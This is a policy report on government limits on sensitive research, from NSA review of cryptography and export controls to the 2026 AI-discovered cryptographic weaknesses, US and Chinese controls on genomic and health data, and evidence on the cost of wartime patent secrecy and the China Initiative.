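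Stanford's lawyers told Hellman that the university could defend him in court but might not be able to protect his students. At a conference that October, he presented two students' papers himself while they stood beside him. Nobody prosecuted him. In May 1978 the Justice Department advised the White House that requiring scientists to get a licence before publishing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional, because it was a "prior restraint", a government ban on speech before it happens. Few researchers learned of this advice until 1980.

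### Voluntary review from 1981

The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, considered asking Congress for a law against publishing sensitive cryptography. Such a law had little chance of passing, so he looked for an agreement with researchers instead. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to find one. In February 1981 the group proposed that researchers voluntarily submit their papers for review before publication.

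Authors would send the NSA their manuscripts around the time they sent them to a journal. The agency would reply quickly, ask for any changes it wanted and explain why, as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could take the dispute to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even then, neither the author nor the journal had to do what the NSA asked.

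George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, cast the only vote against the plan. In 1978 the NSA had briefly used a patent secrecy order to stop him from discussing one of his inventions. He considered the review unnecessary and thought businesses needed open research to protect their data.

The system lasted about ten years. It failed in one case in 1989, when the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students. Xerox, which did a lot of business with the government, agreed, but a reviewer gave a copy of the paper to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online. By then banks and software companies also needed encryption, and the field had become too large for an arrangement that relied on a small group of researchers to cooperate. The effect of the reviews is hard to judge because any findings that were successfully withheld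 never appeared in print.

### Source code as speech

Export law still treated encryption software as a weapon. In the 1990s American companies could generally sell it abroad only with short keys, often of 40 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one. In 1997 a student at the University of California, Berkeley found a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

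In 1994 the State Department decided that anyone could export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but that exporting a disk of the same programs required a licence.

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked whether these rules allowed him to publish a short encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he needed a licence for both. After he sued in 1995, they said for the first time that the paper had never needed one.

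In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld her later judgment in Bernstein's favour by two to one in May 1999. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It also objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague security grounds, without a firm deadline or review by a court. The Ninth Circuit then agreed to rehear the case with more judges and withdrew the opinion, so it never became binding precedent.

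The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing took place. Companies could sell encryption of any strength to customers in most countries after a one-time technical review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. Bernstein continued to challenge the remaining rules until 2003, when a judge dismissed the case after the government said it would not enforce them against him. Meanwhile, another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, had ruled in a separate case that the First Amendment protects source code.

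Lawsuits and commercial pressure both contributed to the change. American software companies complained that foreign competitors were selling strong encryption while they could not, and online shops needed it to protect card payments. The old limits were still causing harm in 2015, when researchers found that many websites accepted the weak "export-grade" encryption of the 1990s, which put their visitors at risk, including Americans.

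### Information born secret

Cryptographers could publish unless the government persuaded or forced them not to. Under the born-secret rule in the Atomic Energy Act, however, information about nuclear weapons stays secret until officials release it, so a private citizen can break the law by combining facts from public sources.

In the early years, nuclear scientists often could not tell what they were allowed to publish and asked for a list of safe subjects. Officials later relaxed the rule for some research. Scientists can work openly on most new ways of separating isotopes, a step in making bomb fuel, until a method shows a reasonable chance of producing useful amounts.

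The main court test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had used unclassified sources to write an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued in March, and Judge Robert Warren blocked publication. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would limit free speech for a while, but wrongly allowing it might contribute to nuclear war.

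In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur researcher containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. The ban had lasted about six months, and no higher court decided whether the born-secret rule was constitutional.

Secrecy is easier to justify for nuclear weapons than for encryption. Few people outside government need to know how to build a hydrogen bomb, and someone who learns how still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. But banks, hospitals and phone companies use encryption and have to replace it themselves if it fails. A born-secret rule for cryptography could stop a bank's engineers from discussing whether their systems were safe.

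### What is confirmed about 2026

AI has made the old dispute over withholding findings more urgent, because models can now find weaknesses that people missed. In July 2026 Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to find two improved cryptographic attacks, one of them on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company published both because neither affected any system in use.

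In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

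The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's new standards for post-quantum cryptography. Those standards use different mathematics and should withstand quantum computers, which could one day break RSA and many other current systems.

The NSA has also confirmed part of this on the record. On 2 December it advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the notice, which referred to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that the agency also wanted operators to be able to change encryption methods easily. The same day, the NSA and two other government bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". British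 officials confirmed the next day that there was an undisclosed discovery, and they too saw no immediate danger.

### What rests on unnamed sources

On 3 December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, citing people familiar with the matter. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency made the request weeks earlier and also asked both companies to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates closely with it. No company or official has publicly confirmed the request.

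Reuters added details from two unnamed people, summarised in *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026). They said Google had also paused its work, in November, and one of them said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether every company had agreed.

Reuters' sources also described rules that the NSA was considering. Researchers might need a government security clearance to do sensitive cryptography at an AI company. The NSA might limit how far companies' customers could use AI to look for flaws in encryption, and might see any significant finding first. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal rules or who would enforce them.

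The NSA denied on 8 December that it was slowing AI, Barrett reported, but the agency could still have asked for a pause in one narrow field without slowing AI as a whole. The joint statement of 5 December did not mention a pause either.

The reports are credible on the main point, since several news organisations published similar accounts and the companies admit to consulting the government closely. It is much less certain how much work stopped. Anthropic published new papers on post-quantum cryptography on 30 November, when its research had supposedly been on hold for at least a month. It may have finished that work before the pause, or the pause may have covered only some of its research.

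If the reports are accurate, the 2026 arrangement is more restrictive than the one from 1981. Prepublication review applied to finished papers, while a pause stops the research itself. The 1981 terms were public, and authors could take disputes to a committee where NSA appointees were a minority. No such committee appears in accounts of the 2026 request. An AI company may also find it harder to refuse than a professor did, especially after the Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June.

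### How long could a secret last?

The main argument for withholding details of a flaw is that it gives people time to replace weak systems before attackers learn how to break them, but this works only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime.

How long a withheld finding stays secret can vary widely. In 1974 researchers at IBM knew of a powerful general method for analysing ciphers and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. It stayed secret for about 16 years, until two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, published it around 1990. By contrast, a mathematician at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, secretly invented a system essentially the same as RSA in 1973, and researchers at MIT invented it independently only four years later.

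A flaw that AI can find will probably stay secret for much less time. Anthropic and OpenAI, working separately, both found weaknesses within a few months. They did not say whether they found the same ones, but VandeHei reported that Google had also made unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The small gap between public models suggests that Chinese developers may not be far behind. The American lead could be longer for unreleased models, though, and those are probably the ones that matter here.

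Replacing encryption often takes longer than that. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to spend several years moving their systems and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. They have skilled engineers and know what the flaws are, but a hospital that depends on old equipment may need much longer.

According to a rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca, some data will be exposed if *x* + *y* is greater than *z*, where *x* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* is the number of years needed to replace the encryption, and *z* is the number of years until an attacker can break it.

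Suppose a hospital's records must stay private for ten years and the hospital needs two years to switch to new encryption. A record sent just before the switch must stay secret until year 12. If an attacker can break the old encryption in year 5, that record will be exposed seven years too early. The attacker only has to copy the record when it is sent and wait. The NSA warned in its notice that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

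Switching to new encryption faster protects new records but not those that someone has already copied. Withholding the details of an attack can protect both, because it may increase *z*, the time until attackers can break the old encryption. This is a good reason to keep the details secret even after most organisations have switched, but only until others find the attack.

### Have defenders learned enough?

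Defenders benefit most from knowing what to switch to, and the government has published this in its post-quantum standards. An engineer can install the replacements without knowing how to attack the old systems. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, also publicly urged organisations to switch.

Engineers know less about what to replace first. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had received a briefing but could not yet share all the details. He told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common type of encryption. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, concluded from the NSA's advice that some widely used elliptic-curve systems were probably much weaker than experts had thought, while RSA might still be acceptable for a short time. Tsai's post quotes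 both men. A bank that cannot replace everything at once would plan differently depending on which of them it believed.

If Valsorda could use the NSA's advice to work out which systems were probably weak, a foreign intelligence agency could too. Refusing to name those systems may therefore protect them less than it seems to, while leaving ordinary companies to guess. Naming them would still carry some risk, because it would confirm for attackers where to look.

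The lack of detail also caused alarm. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that mixed messages left even security experts unsure how serious the danger was. Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic-curve signatures, fell sharply that week.

### Withholding results or stopping research

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026), the MIT cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports caution about publishing discoveries but opposes slowing discovery itself. When a finding threatens a system in use, she wants AI companies, security agencies and researchers to coordinate so that there is time to assess it and make repairs. She opposes slowing discovery because cryptography became strong through decades of open attempts to break it, and because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few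 laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but many other cryptographers share her view of open testing.

The joint statement cites her argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. This would be an odd argument for Anthropic and OpenAI to endorse if they had already paused their own research at the NSA's request, though they may have agreed reluctantly.

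Goldwasser's argument does not fully answer the fear, which VandeHei attributes to intelligence officials, that China could steal the American companies' work. If an American laboratory is well ahead and cannot protect its files, finishing work on an attack might help a rival more than it helps defenders, because it produces a result that spies could steal.

That concern is strongest for systems that everyone already plans to abandon. Once the NSA has told people to stop using a system, publishing a more efficient way to break it does little to help them defend themselves.

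The replacements are different, because it is valuable to find their flaws before billions of devices depend on them. Experts had examined HAWK for two years before Anthropic's model found its weakness, and its designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the result, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought this was an ideal time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was still choosing its new systems. His exception was the possibility that AI might undermine all the mathematical problems those systems depend on.

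A pause on all cryptography research would therefore stop the most useful work along with the most dangerous. Castro (2026) similarly argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding flaws could leave American consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Requiring clearances would add to the problem, because many cryptographers are foreign citizens, who generally cannot get them. Limits on commercial AI users could also affect university researchers who test the new standards with a company's model.

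The proposal for a first look raises the same conflict of interest as the NSA's early access to AI models, since the agency could use a flaw to spy instead of warning defenders. IBM's secret from 1974 shows both possibilities. The company designed a cipher to resist the secret method, and the cipher became an American standard, so its users were protected from the method without knowing why. Some designers elsewhere, unaware of the method, built ciphers that were weak against it, which is partly why the secret helped the United States for many years. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM researchers, explained in 1994 that publishing the method would have reduced the American advantage over other countries in cryptography.

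## What do security limits on data do to research?

A government can limit the data researchers work with even if it cannot stop them from making discoveries. Medical research depends on large collections of personal data, and scientists often combine patient data from several countries because one country has too few patients with a particular disease. In 2025 the United States restricted much of this sharing with China and five other countries. China had already restricted sharing in the other direction.

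### Why data became a security matter

Location data is the clearest example of the danger. In 2024 the magazine WIRED obtained advertising data from an American broker and used it to track phones around military sites in Germany. It found signals from up to 189 devices inside Büchel Air Base, where the United States reportedly keeps nuclear weapons. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the rule that now limits such sales, cites the investigation. Officials feared that a foreign government could use similar data to find people with access to secret sites and blackmail them.

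Genomes are sensitive because they can identify people even after a researcher removes the names, for example through relatives who have uploaded their DNA to genealogy websites. People can change a leaked password but not a leaked genome. American intelligence officials say China has tried to get Americans' genomic data by investing in companies, working with hospitals and buying datasets. AI makes such collections more useful because it can search and combine them quickly.

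Developers can also train capable AI models on biological data. The worry is that someone in any country could use such a model to design a dangerous pathogen. ESM3, a model of proteins, was trained without data on viral proteins and did much worse on tasks involving viruses. Evo 2, a model of DNA, had a similar weakness after its developers left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants.

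The Justice Department was more open about its reasons than the Commerce Department was when it restricted Fable 5. Justice asked for public comments twice and answered them at length. It used classified evidence, but said the public evidence was enough to justify the rule.

### The Justice Department's rule

The rule, 28 CFR Part 202, took effect on 8 April 2025. The Justice Department began enforcing it on 8 July, according to Health Law Advisor's *DOJ's Final Rule on Bulk Data Transfers* (2025). It names China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. It covers organisations that are based in those countries or at least half owned from there, people who mainly live there, and the organisations' foreign employees elsewhere. Nationality alone does not bring someone under the rule, so a Chinese citizen living in Boston is a "U.S. person", although the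 deemed-export rule could treat the same person as a foreign recipient.

Americans may not sell or license bulk personal data to anyone the rule covers. If they follow federal security requirements, such as masking or encrypting the data, they may still employ covered parties, buy services from them or accept their investment. Even then, any such deal that gives bulk access to genomic or similar biological data needs a licence or an exemption.

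Whether data counts as "bulk" depends on how many Americans it describes. The department adds together everything that one American organisation provides to the same foreign party within 12 months.

| Type of data | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological measurements, such as a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
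| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as a name with a passport number | 100,000 people |

A dataset that combines several types of data is subject to the lowest of their limits. Removing names or encrypting the data does not exempt it from the rule.

The department chose these limits by order of magnitude because it thought the evidence could not support anything more precise. It also found no data showing that choosing a limit of 100 rather than 1,000, for example, would change the cost to the economy. The choice might well matter to a geneticist studying a few hundred patients, whose data would exceed the lower limit but not the higher one.

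The exemptions protect a lot of medical research. They cover clinical trials regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration, data that regulators need to approve a medicine, and work under a federal grant. The rule also excludes data already available in open databases. Privately funded research has no general exemption. COGR's *Response to DOJ NPRM*, submitted on behalf of leading American research universities, made this its main objection. The Justice Department replied that federal agencies can attach security conditions to their own grants, while nobody imposes equivalent protections on private ones.

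### A project with 101 genomes

Suppose an American university uses a private foundation's money to sequence the genomes of 100 American patients with a rare disease, and pays a laboratory in Shanghai to analyse them. The rule applies from 101 people, so it does not cover this project. If the university enrols one more patient and sends that genome to Shanghai within the same 12 months, it breaks the law unless it has a licence. The department aims to answer licence applications within 45 days of receiving all the information it needs.

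Small changes to the 101-genome project would change the result. Two of the cases below follow the department's examples on federal grants, which CustomsMobile (2025) reproduces.

| Change to the project | Result |
|---|---|
| The Shanghai scientists are unpaid co-authors | Outside the rule |
| A Chinese university funds the study and receives the genomes in return | Prohibited |
| A US federal grant covers the genomic research, including the Shanghai contract | Exempt, but the funder may set conditions |
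| A US federal grant pays only for equipment | Prohibited |
| A Chinese citizen living in Boston does the analysis instead | Outside the rule |

Payment therefore matters more than the number of patients. The university could send thousands of genomes to an unpaid co-author in Shanghai, and China's intelligence services could learn just as much from them as from genomes sent under a contract. The department reasonably wanted to close the commercial market without stopping ordinary scientific collaboration, but this leaves a large gap if the danger comes from the data itself.

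Universities may be stricter than the law. UC Merced's *DOJ Bulk Data Rule* gives the genomic limit as 100 or more people, which would cover the original project. The University of California's *Guidance on DOJ Bulk Data Rule* (2026) says the federal exemption covers activities "fully funded" by the government, although private donors pay part of the cost in one of the Justice Department's examples. A cautious compliance office could stop either project even though both are legal.

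### The closed health databases

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, went further with its own data. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), issued on 2 April, barred institutions in the same six countries from its controlled-access databases from 4 April. Researchers must apply to use these databases because they hold detailed information about individuals. The bar applies however few patients the data cover and whether or not anyone pays.

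The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) closed 21 databases to institutions in China and five other countries, including databases on cancer, genetic variation and brain diseases, according to the University of Marburg's *Researchers from China and five other ‘countries of concern’ barred from NIH* (2025), a reposted news report. It also halted projects that used the databases and had collaborators in the six countries, so some scientists elsewhere lost work too. An NIH spokesperson confirmed that the agency was ending projects by researchers in those countries, according to Fierce Biotech's *NIH blocks researchers in China, Russia and other countries from multiple databases*.

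This ban also depends on where researchers work. An American professor at a university in Hong Kong loses access, while a Chinese postdoctoral researcher at Stanford can keep it.

In December 2025 NIH (2025) proposed extending controls to genomes, health records and several other types of human data from all the research it supports. Scientists could share these data openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the risk was very low, or if a law or treaty required or authorised it. Other databases holding controlled data would have to restrict sharing with the six countries. The Justice Department's rule exempts open databases, but under NIH's draft fewer new datasets would be open. NIH was still considering the draft in November 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes.

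### China's rules

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, requires officials to classify data by its importance to the state and restricts exports of "important data". The government has been slow to define that category, so researchers may not know whether a dataset qualifies. Under rules from 2024, an organisation that sends sensitive personal information about 10,000 or more people abroad in a calendar year generally needs a government security assessment.

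China has separate rules for genetic data. Since 2019 foreign organisations have had to work with a Chinese partner to use Chinese people's genetic samples, and they usually need official approval. The partner must notify the government and give it a backup copy before sharing the resulting data abroad. Under detailed rules from 2023, sharing the genome sequences of more than 500 people also requires a security review. In 2018, before these rules took effect, the government disclosed that it had penalised the genomics company BGI and a Shanghai hospital for working with Oxford University on Chinese genetic data without permission.

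One commenter accused the Justice Department of copying China's numerical limits. The department answered that American law allows data transfers unless a specific ban applies, while China restricts exports unless they fall below a limit or qualify for an exemption. This comparison is fair overall, since China's rules apply to partners in every foreign country and to unpaid research. But the American rule can be stricter for a paid genomics project. China reviews a transfer of 501 genomes and may approve it, while the United States prohibits a paid transfer of 101 genomes to China unless an exemption or licence applies.

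Both systems can apply to a joint project. If an American and a Chinese hospital each had 600 patients with the same disease, the Chinese hospital would need a security review to send its patients' genomes to America, and the American hospital might need a licence to send its own to China. If either government refused, at least one team would have only its own 600 genomes and might miss a genetic cause too rare to detect in that many patients.

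### The effect on research so far

The best-documented effects are changes in access and administration. *UCLA to limit data sharing with 'countries of concern'* (2026), in UCLA's student newspaper, the Daily Bruin, reports that NIH closed 21 databases and that more than a dozen American universities had complied with the federal data limits by October 2026. UCLA announced a review process that month, a year and a half after the Justice Department's rule took effect. These facts show that the restrictions reached laboratories, but not how many studies ended or which discoveries were delayed.

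Yicai's *US Access Ban to Biomedical Data to Hinder Innovative Int'l Cooperation Projects*, published three days after NIH's bar began, reports Chinese experts' predictions that the bar would damage important joint projects. The experts knew the field, but it was too early to measure any effects. The Justice Department was equally confident of the opposite. It rejected researchers' warnings partly because they had supplied no evidence of harm, but the researchers could hardly have measured the effects of a rule that did not yet exist.

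NIH could answer some of these questions from its own records, because it approves each project that uses controlled data. It could publish how many projects it closed, what they studied and how many moved to other databases. Researchers could then compare the affected Chinese groups with similar groups that kept their access, such as those in Singapore. Paper counts alone would be a poor measure, because a large database supports many routine studies as well as important ones. A decline in joint American and Chinese papers would not show the effect of the access limits alone, because visas and funding changed over the same period.

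The security benefit of these limits also needs to be measured. A ban on new downloads does not remove copies that Chinese institutions already hold, and spies can still steal data from American hospitals.

### Tiers for dangerous biological data

The Justice Department's rule does little about AI models that could help design pathogens. It explicitly excludes pathogen data in human biological datasets, because its purpose is to protect Americans' personal information. Several biosecurity researchers have proposed a different system for pathogen data, in which access would depend on how dangerous the data is.

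*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) proposed sorting datasets into "Biosecurity Data Levels" by the abilities they could give an AI model. Most biological data would stay open, and each higher level would add further controls. The proposal concentrated on new data about viruses, especially functional data, which are experimental results that link a virus's genes to its behaviour. A table showing which mutations help a virus spread would be an obvious candidate for controls. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) developed the idea for pathogen data in more detail.

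The performance of ESM3 and Evo 2 supports the idea that withholding data can weaken a model's dangerous abilities. The controls would affect few scientists if they covered only a small class of new experiments. But leaving data out of one model achieves little if the data is still online, because anyone can further train an open-weight model on it. Jaspreet Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access, but that nobody should post such data where "no one can track who downloads it". She added that AI developers had to guess which data was risky because they had no expert guidance.

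Managed access might increase sharing in some cases. Judd (2026) argues that managed access would make it safe to open and combine federal biological data now scattered among many repositories. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar tiers for AI tools, with checks on who uses them. The two ideas depend on each other, since restricting a dataset is of limited use if anyone can download a model trained on it.

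Supporters of open science worry most about emergencies. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposals but asks how they would have worked in early 2020. Scientists published the virus's genome that January, and companies began designing vaccines within days. Laboratories later openly shared measurements of how mutations affected the virus's ability to bind to human cells and escape antibodies, which helped others assess new variants. Those measurements resemble the functional data that the proposals would control. An emergency exception could help, but officials would have to activate it before they knew how serious an outbreak was. Scientists in small laboratories abroad might also wait longer for approval than well-known American scientists.

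### Analysis without taking the data away

Researchers can sometimes analyze data without receiving a copy of it. In supervised access, the data stays on a secure server, researchers send in an analysis, and only the results leave. OpenSAFELY, a British system for health records, works this way. Researchers write their code using artificial patient data, the system runs it on the real records, and staff check the results before releasing them. In 2020 a team used it to study risk factors for COVID-19 deaths among more than 17 million adults.

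For one narrow purpose, NIH already lets scientists use genomes without seeing them. Cheap DNA tests read only some positions in a genome, and a program can estimate the rest by comparing the results with thousands of fully sequenced genomes. Scientists upload their partial data to the TOPMed server and receive the estimates, but not the genomes used for comparison. The server deletes the uploaded data after seven days.

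Results can still reveal private information. Suppose a researcher asks how many of 101 patients carry a mutation and is told seven. The researcher then asks about the same group without one particular patient and is told six, so that patient must carry the mutation. Staff can block such pairs of questions, but spotting them takes time and expertise.

AI training is harder to supervise because a model can memorise its training data, which then leaves the secure server with the model. The Justice Department gives the example of a chatbot that can reproduce the health data it was trained on. If an American company knowingly licenses the chatbot to a covered Chinese customer, the department treats the licence as a prohibited transfer of the data. NIH has also restricted the use of its controlled data for generative AI models, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Enhancing Security Measures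 for NIH Controlled-Access Data*.

A blanket bar is cheaper and simpler. It also addresses a real concern about copies held in China, where the law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. A university in Shanghai might be unable to protect a downloaded database from its own government, however honest its scientists are. This argument for a bar is much weaker if the university never receives a copy. A bar based on nationality would be harder still to defend, because it would also exclude Chinese students working on secure servers in American laboratories.

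The Justice Department accepts some of this reasoning for health records. It lets an American hospital pay a Chinese contractor to work on them if the contractor sees only suitably masked data. It does not allow this for genomes. NIH's ban even covers AnVIL, a cloud platform where researchers can analyse genetic data without downloading it. NIH could have blocked downloads from the six countries and still let approved scientists there run analyses on American servers, with staff checking the results.

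## How much have restrictions reduced scientific exchange?

It is too early to measure how much the American limits on health and genetic data have harmed science, but researchers can assess older restrictions by counting years of patents and papers. The most convincing studies compare scientists or firms under a restriction with similar ones not subject to it.

### Patents kept secret in the Second World War

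In July 1940 Congress allowed the US patent office to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm public safety or defence. By the end of the war the office had issued more than 11,000 secrecy orders, covering about one in 25 patent applications. Many concerned radar and cryptography, but others concerned synthetic rubber and materials with ordinary commercial uses. Inventors who broke an order risked two years in prison, and they had no right of appeal. The office cancelled nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945.

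*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses this episode to measure how secrecy affected invention. It first compares firms that had patented before the war and received at least one secrecy order, according to the share of their wartime applications that became secret. In 1946–50, a firm whose applications in a field had all become secret was about 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field than a firm with almost none, after allowing for their pre-war records. Among firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, the gap was 67 points, and it was still 40 points in 1956–60. Firms that did research for the government during the war showed no clear effect, perhaps because they still had a customer for their secret inventions.

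A firm that stops patenting may still be inventing but keeping its results secret. Gross thinks many of these firms really did cut or redirect their research. Small firms changed more than large ones. If firms were only avoiding the patent office, large firms should have changed more, because they usually find it easier to rely on trade secrets.

To see whether secrecy kept products off the market, Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 chemical terms that had first appeared in wartime patent titles. A typical catalogue contained about 10% of the terms from ordinary patents. The 1944 and 1946 catalogues contained almost none of the terms from secret patents, but the difference had disappeared by 1949. The search covered only one company, and other manufacturers may have sold products that did the same job.

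Secrecy also seems to have delayed work by other inventors. Because nearly all the orders ended together, an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years and one from 1945 for only a few months. Gross compared secret patents with open ones of the same type and year, and counted how often later patents cited them. Among firms without wartime research contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited than those from 1940. The difference appeared in patents filed three or four years later and then faded, which suggests a delay of a few years rather than a permanent loss. He found no such effect among government contractors, who could get permission to share their inventions, or across all secret patents combined.

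The policy largely achieved its aim. Gross took 1,143 new technical terms from wartime patent titles and tracked their use in other patents and in books. Use of terms from secret patents jumped in 1945 relative to terms from open ones, with no such difference earlier in the war. The orders therefore seem to have kept the technology out of print, though this method cannot show what German or Japanese spies knew.

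Officials did not choose inventions at random, so secret patents may have differed from open ones in other ways. To check for this, Gross looked at about 13,000 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open, and these did not show the same pattern. He is less sure about the effect on American invention as a whole, because the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war. The orders may have badly hurt some small firms without slowing American invention much.

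### Investigations of scientists with Chinese ties

In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. Many of its university cases involved lesser allegations, usually that a scientist had failed to disclose Chinese ties on a grant application. The department openly investigated about 150 academic scientists and brought criminal charges against about two dozen, according to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022). One of those charged, the MIT engineer Gang Chen, was arrested in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. The department stopped using the programme's name in early 2022.

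In a separate campaign, the NIH director asked universities in August 2018 to look for undisclosed foreign funding. By July 2021 the known cases involved 214 scientists, and about 90% of the cases concerned China. Some scientists lost their grants or their jobs.

Three research teams have since looked for effects on the much larger group of scientists who were not investigated. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied biomedical researchers. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) followed grants across science and engineering. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) also looked at where students went and whether they stayed.

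| Study | Comparison | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US scientists with Chinese co-authors; 78,086 with other foreign co-authors only | About 2% fewer biomedical papers and 10% fewer citations to them after 2018 |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with at least three papers with Chinese co-authors; 13,685 similar scientists with other foreign co-authors | 17.5% less US federal funding a year; 8% had stopped publishing by the end of 2021, against 5% |
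| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese students and scientists, with a separate comparison group for each outcome | 15% less likely to start a US doctorate and 4% less likely to stay afterwards; output of those in the US 8–11% lower |

Jia and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the investigations mattered. Their two groups followed similar paths until 2018 and diverged in 2019. The losses were larger in fields that depended heavily on NIH money or on Chinese partners. Scientists at universities with publicly known investigations did no worse than those elsewhere, so the effect seems to have spread well beyond the people under suspicion. The scientists did not make up for lost Chinese partners by working more with other countries.

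The 10% fall in citations is harder to interpret than the small fall in papers, because Jia and colleagues could not tell whether the papers were worse or other scientists had become reluctant to cite them. Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China cited American research less after 2016, especially recent work. Americans with Chinese co-authors probably have more readers in China than their colleagues do, so they could lose citations even if their work was as good as before.

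Funding may have fallen because agencies rejected more applications or because scientists submitted fewer. In interviews with Jia and colleagues, some scientists said they had to choose between American grants and Chinese partners, because any mistake on a disclosure form might lead to an investigation. Two had lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them had almost closed their laboratory.

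Many scientists responded by changing subject. Li and colleagues measured this by checking whether a scientist's new papers cited the same journals as the old ones. Those who changed subject most generally lost less funding, but changing subject did not protect scientists of Asian descent, early-career scientists or those in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology. The change itself may not have protected the others either, because scientists with broad skills may find it easier both to change subject and to win grants.

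The three studies are only partly independent, because they all rely heavily on Dimensions, a database of publications and grants, and cover many of the same years. They also estimate ethnicity from names, which leads to some errors. But they use different outcomes and comparison groups, and all find losses among scientists in the United States. The effect in China is less clear. Flynn and colleagues found little or no fall in output among Chinese scientists who had relied on American research, while Jia and colleagues found that the worst-affected fields grew more slowly in both countries.

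### Fear and departures

Flynn and colleagues date the start of the decline to 2016, two years before the China Initiative. Anti-Chinese rhetoric had risen sharply during that year's presidential campaign. The effects reached people the government had little reason to target, including ethnically Chinese scientists from other countries and those with no professional ties to China. Chinese applications and enrolments fell more at universities in Republican-leaning states. The researchers conclude that many people stayed away because they expected hostility, although no rule barred them.

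If this is right, formal restrictions caused only part of the loss, and lifting them might not bring the students back. But officials can also cause fear that lasts after a programme ends. The China Initiative did not ban collaboration, and most scientists with Chinese partners were never accused of anything. A scientist who read about Gang Chen's arrest could still reasonably decide that a joint paper was not worth the risk.

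Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities. They found that 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying again. Most of those avoiding grants feared legal trouble over mistakes in their paperwork.

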